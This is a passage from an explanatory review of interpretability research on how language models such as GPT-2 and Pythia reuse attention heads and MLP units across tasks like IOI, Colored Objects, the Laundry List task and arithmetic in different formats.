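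Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model can't produce the signal on its own because the information it needs arrives too late. The content gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13, so the model may still be determining which object the question is about when the inhibition heads act. If so, deeper models might do better, because they have later layers in which to repeat the step.

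Newer models often solve the Colored Objects task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna et al., 2025) reports an accuracy of 1.00 for Qwen 2.5, 0.99 for Llama 3, 0.93 for Mistral, 0.88 for Gemma 2 and 0.55 for OLMo. A model that succeeds would be a better place to look for inhibition on this task than one that is wrong half the time.

### GPT-2 large and XL

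In a preliminary comparison, Merullo and colleagues patched from each head directly to the output in the two larger GPT-2 models. They then compared the ten most important heads for IOI with the ten most important for Colored Objects.

| Model | Attention heads | Top-ten heads shared by the two tasks | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 5 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 0 | 0.08 |

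The five shared heads in GPT-2 large are all mover heads. In GPT-2 XL, the two lists have no heads in common. Nine of the ten IOI heads are in layers 35 to 42, while eight of the ten Colored Objects heads are in layers 21 to 33.

Merullo and colleagues then found that four of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL act as mover heads on both IOI and Colored Objects, and one acts as a negative mover head on both. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more paths to the answer, so two tasks are less likely to use the same heads even if the heads do the same things.

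A cutoff at ten heads may exaggerate the difference. If thirty heads can copy a word and each contributes a little, small changes in their ranking could produce two quite different top tens. Comparing the effect sizes of all the heads would be more informative than comparing two short lists. The result for roles has the same limitation as the repair. Even if a head would copy a color it attended to, the model may hardly rely on that head in this task.

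Even so, the 78% overlap appears to be specific to GPT-2 medium. Results from the larger models support a general claim about the roles of heads, but they cover only the last step of the circuit.

### An inhibition signal that indicates a position

The repair raises the question of why a signal for avoiding names also works on colors. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) examined what the inhibition heads in GPT-2 small send to mover head 9.9.

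They started with the weights. A composition score measures how well the output of an earlier head matches what a later head reads:

score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

Here W₁ is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, W₂ is the matrix that determines where the later head attends, and ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a matrix. For whole heads, the scores were too noisy to distinguish known connections from random ones. The researchers then used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 components, each of which can write along only one direction. One component stood out in each inhibition head, and in head 8.6 it scored five standard deviations above the average component.

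Removing this one component from a head usually reduced head 9.9's preference for attending to the right name by 7% to 14%, though removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring component in each inhibition head and removed the other 63, the preference fell from 0.7 to 0.3, so a few directions accounted for nearly half of the effect. When they kept only each head's largest component instead, the preference fell to 0.04.

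They then replaced the output of a single inhibition head with a chosen amount of its special component. Changing the amount in one direction made head 9.9 attend less to the first name, and changing it in the other direction made it attend less to the second, whichever name was repeated in the prompt. The inserted signal came from the weights and contained nothing about Mary or John, so it could only have meant something like "avoid the first" or "avoid the second".

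This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that position matters more than the name itself in the S-inhibition signal. It also makes the repair in GPT-2 medium easier to understand, because a signal that indicates a place in a list could be equally useful for names, colors or anything else. However, the experiment was on a different model.

### Finding the missing item in a list

*Talking Heads* introduced the Laundry List task to test the signal on more than two candidates. Each prompt lists objects to buy and then gives the order of buying them, leaving out the last. For example, if the list is a pencil, a mug and an apple, and the shopper buys the apple and then the mug, the answer is "pencil". As in IOI, the right answer is the one item that doesn't repeat.

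GPT-2 small was 64% accurate with three objects and less accurate with longer lists. The inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects, as they would in IOI. This is better evidence of reuse than the repair, because the heads behaved this way without intervention.

The researchers next set the special components of three inhibition heads to many combinations of values and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to. With a few objects, the three-dimensional space of combinations divided neatly into one region for each place in the list. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented. The researchers think this crowding helps explain why the model fails on long lists.

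When the researchers set the components to the region for the right answer, accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it reached about 51%, as high as the unaltered model's accuracy with four. As in the repair, they used the right answer to choose the intervention, so the improvement shows that later heads can use a better signal, but not that the model could have produced one.

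In ordinary web text, the same heads were most active in lists and other places where repetition would be wrong. After "serotonin, dopamine, and", for instance, they attended to the items already mentioned. This suggests that the heads help avoid repetition in general, and that IOI is one case.

The researchers also found a similar channel in Pythia-160M, from inhibition head 6.6 to head 9.5, which they describe as a mover head. Haklay and colleagues, using role groups from Tigges and colleagues, also list 6.6 as an inhibition head, but they list 9.5 as a copy suppression head, which lowers the score of the right name. If both studies used the same version of the model, they agree about the connection but disagree about what 9.5 does.

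### Keeping the heads fixed and changing the format

Measuring overlap requires two searches, and each adds its own errors. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, instead selected heads on one kind of prompt and ablated them on another.

The researchers' first kind of prompt is a string of 200 Bs and Cs in varying proportions, followed by 50 As and a request for one of two answers, such as "yes" or "no". Neither answer is right. The researchers measured how the model's preference between the answers changed when they replaced 50 Bs and 150 Cs with 150 Bs and 50 Cs. They then looked for a small set of heads that removed this change when ablated and reproduced it when patched.

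The second kind of prompt contains 16 short reports about two opposite states, such as whether an item is open or closed. Half are negative, as in "the item is not closed", so counting the words "open" and "closed" doesn't help. The model has to answer whether more reports support one state than the other. Pythia-410M was right 77.2% of the time.

| Eight heads ablated | Drop in accuracy on the reports |
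|---|---|
| Selected on the reports | 15.2 points |
| Selected on the letter strings | 8.2 points |
| Random, from the same layers | 0.8 points |

The model uses some of the same heads for the letters and the reports. The heads selected on letters caused about half as much damage as those selected on the reports, and about ten times as much as random heads. In a larger set of tests, the drop was 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2.

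It's less clear what the model uses the shared heads for, because both formats end in "yes" or "no". The heads might weigh evidence or only produce the answer, and Li and colleagues say their results can't distinguish the two. Another experiment suggests that the answer words matter. They selected a set of heads using the answers "various" and "successful", then kept that set fixed while changing the answers. Ablating these heads removed 77% of the effect for "yes" and "no" but only 38% for "cat" and "dog", while ablating heads newly selected for "cat" and "dog" removed 64%.

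Reuse can also fail when only the order of the letters changes. Patching a set of eight heads selected on one order sometimes reproduced most of the effect on another order, but sometimes gave a worse match than no patching.

This method would suit Colored Objects. Researchers could select heads on IOI prompts alone, ablate them on Colored Objects, and compare the effect with that of ablating random heads in the same layers or heads selected on Colored Objects. GPT-2 medium's accuracy is only 49.6%, and guessing would give about 33%, so they would also need to measure the logit difference. The two tasks have different answer words, which would avoid one problem with the yes-or-no experiment. However, mover heads copy answers in both tasks, so researchers would need to ablate the mover heads and the earlier heads separately to see whether anything beyond copying transfers.

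### Comparing right and wrong answers

Reuse can also vary between prompts. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on sums written in digits ("44 + 22") and the same sums written in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, while with words it was 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

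For each model, the study identified the 1% of MLP units that mattered most for each format. The units for digits overlapped most with those for English, with an average Jaccard index of 0.145, followed by Spanish (0.078) and Italian (0.069). Models with more overlap between digits and English were also more accurate in English (r = 0.75).

The same relationship held for individual sums. Models almost always got the answer in words wrong when they made little use of the units for digits. They were right more often when they used those units heavily, but were still often wrong. De Varda and colleagues note that they can measure whether two formats use the same units but can't tell what those units compute.

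A similar comparison could be made for Colored Objects, where GPT-2 medium gets 496 prompts right and 504 wrong. If the inhibition heads attend more to the wrong colors when the model is right, the model may sometimes use inhibition without the repair. If their attention is the same in both groups, the repair probably activated a connection that plays little part in how the model normally does the task.
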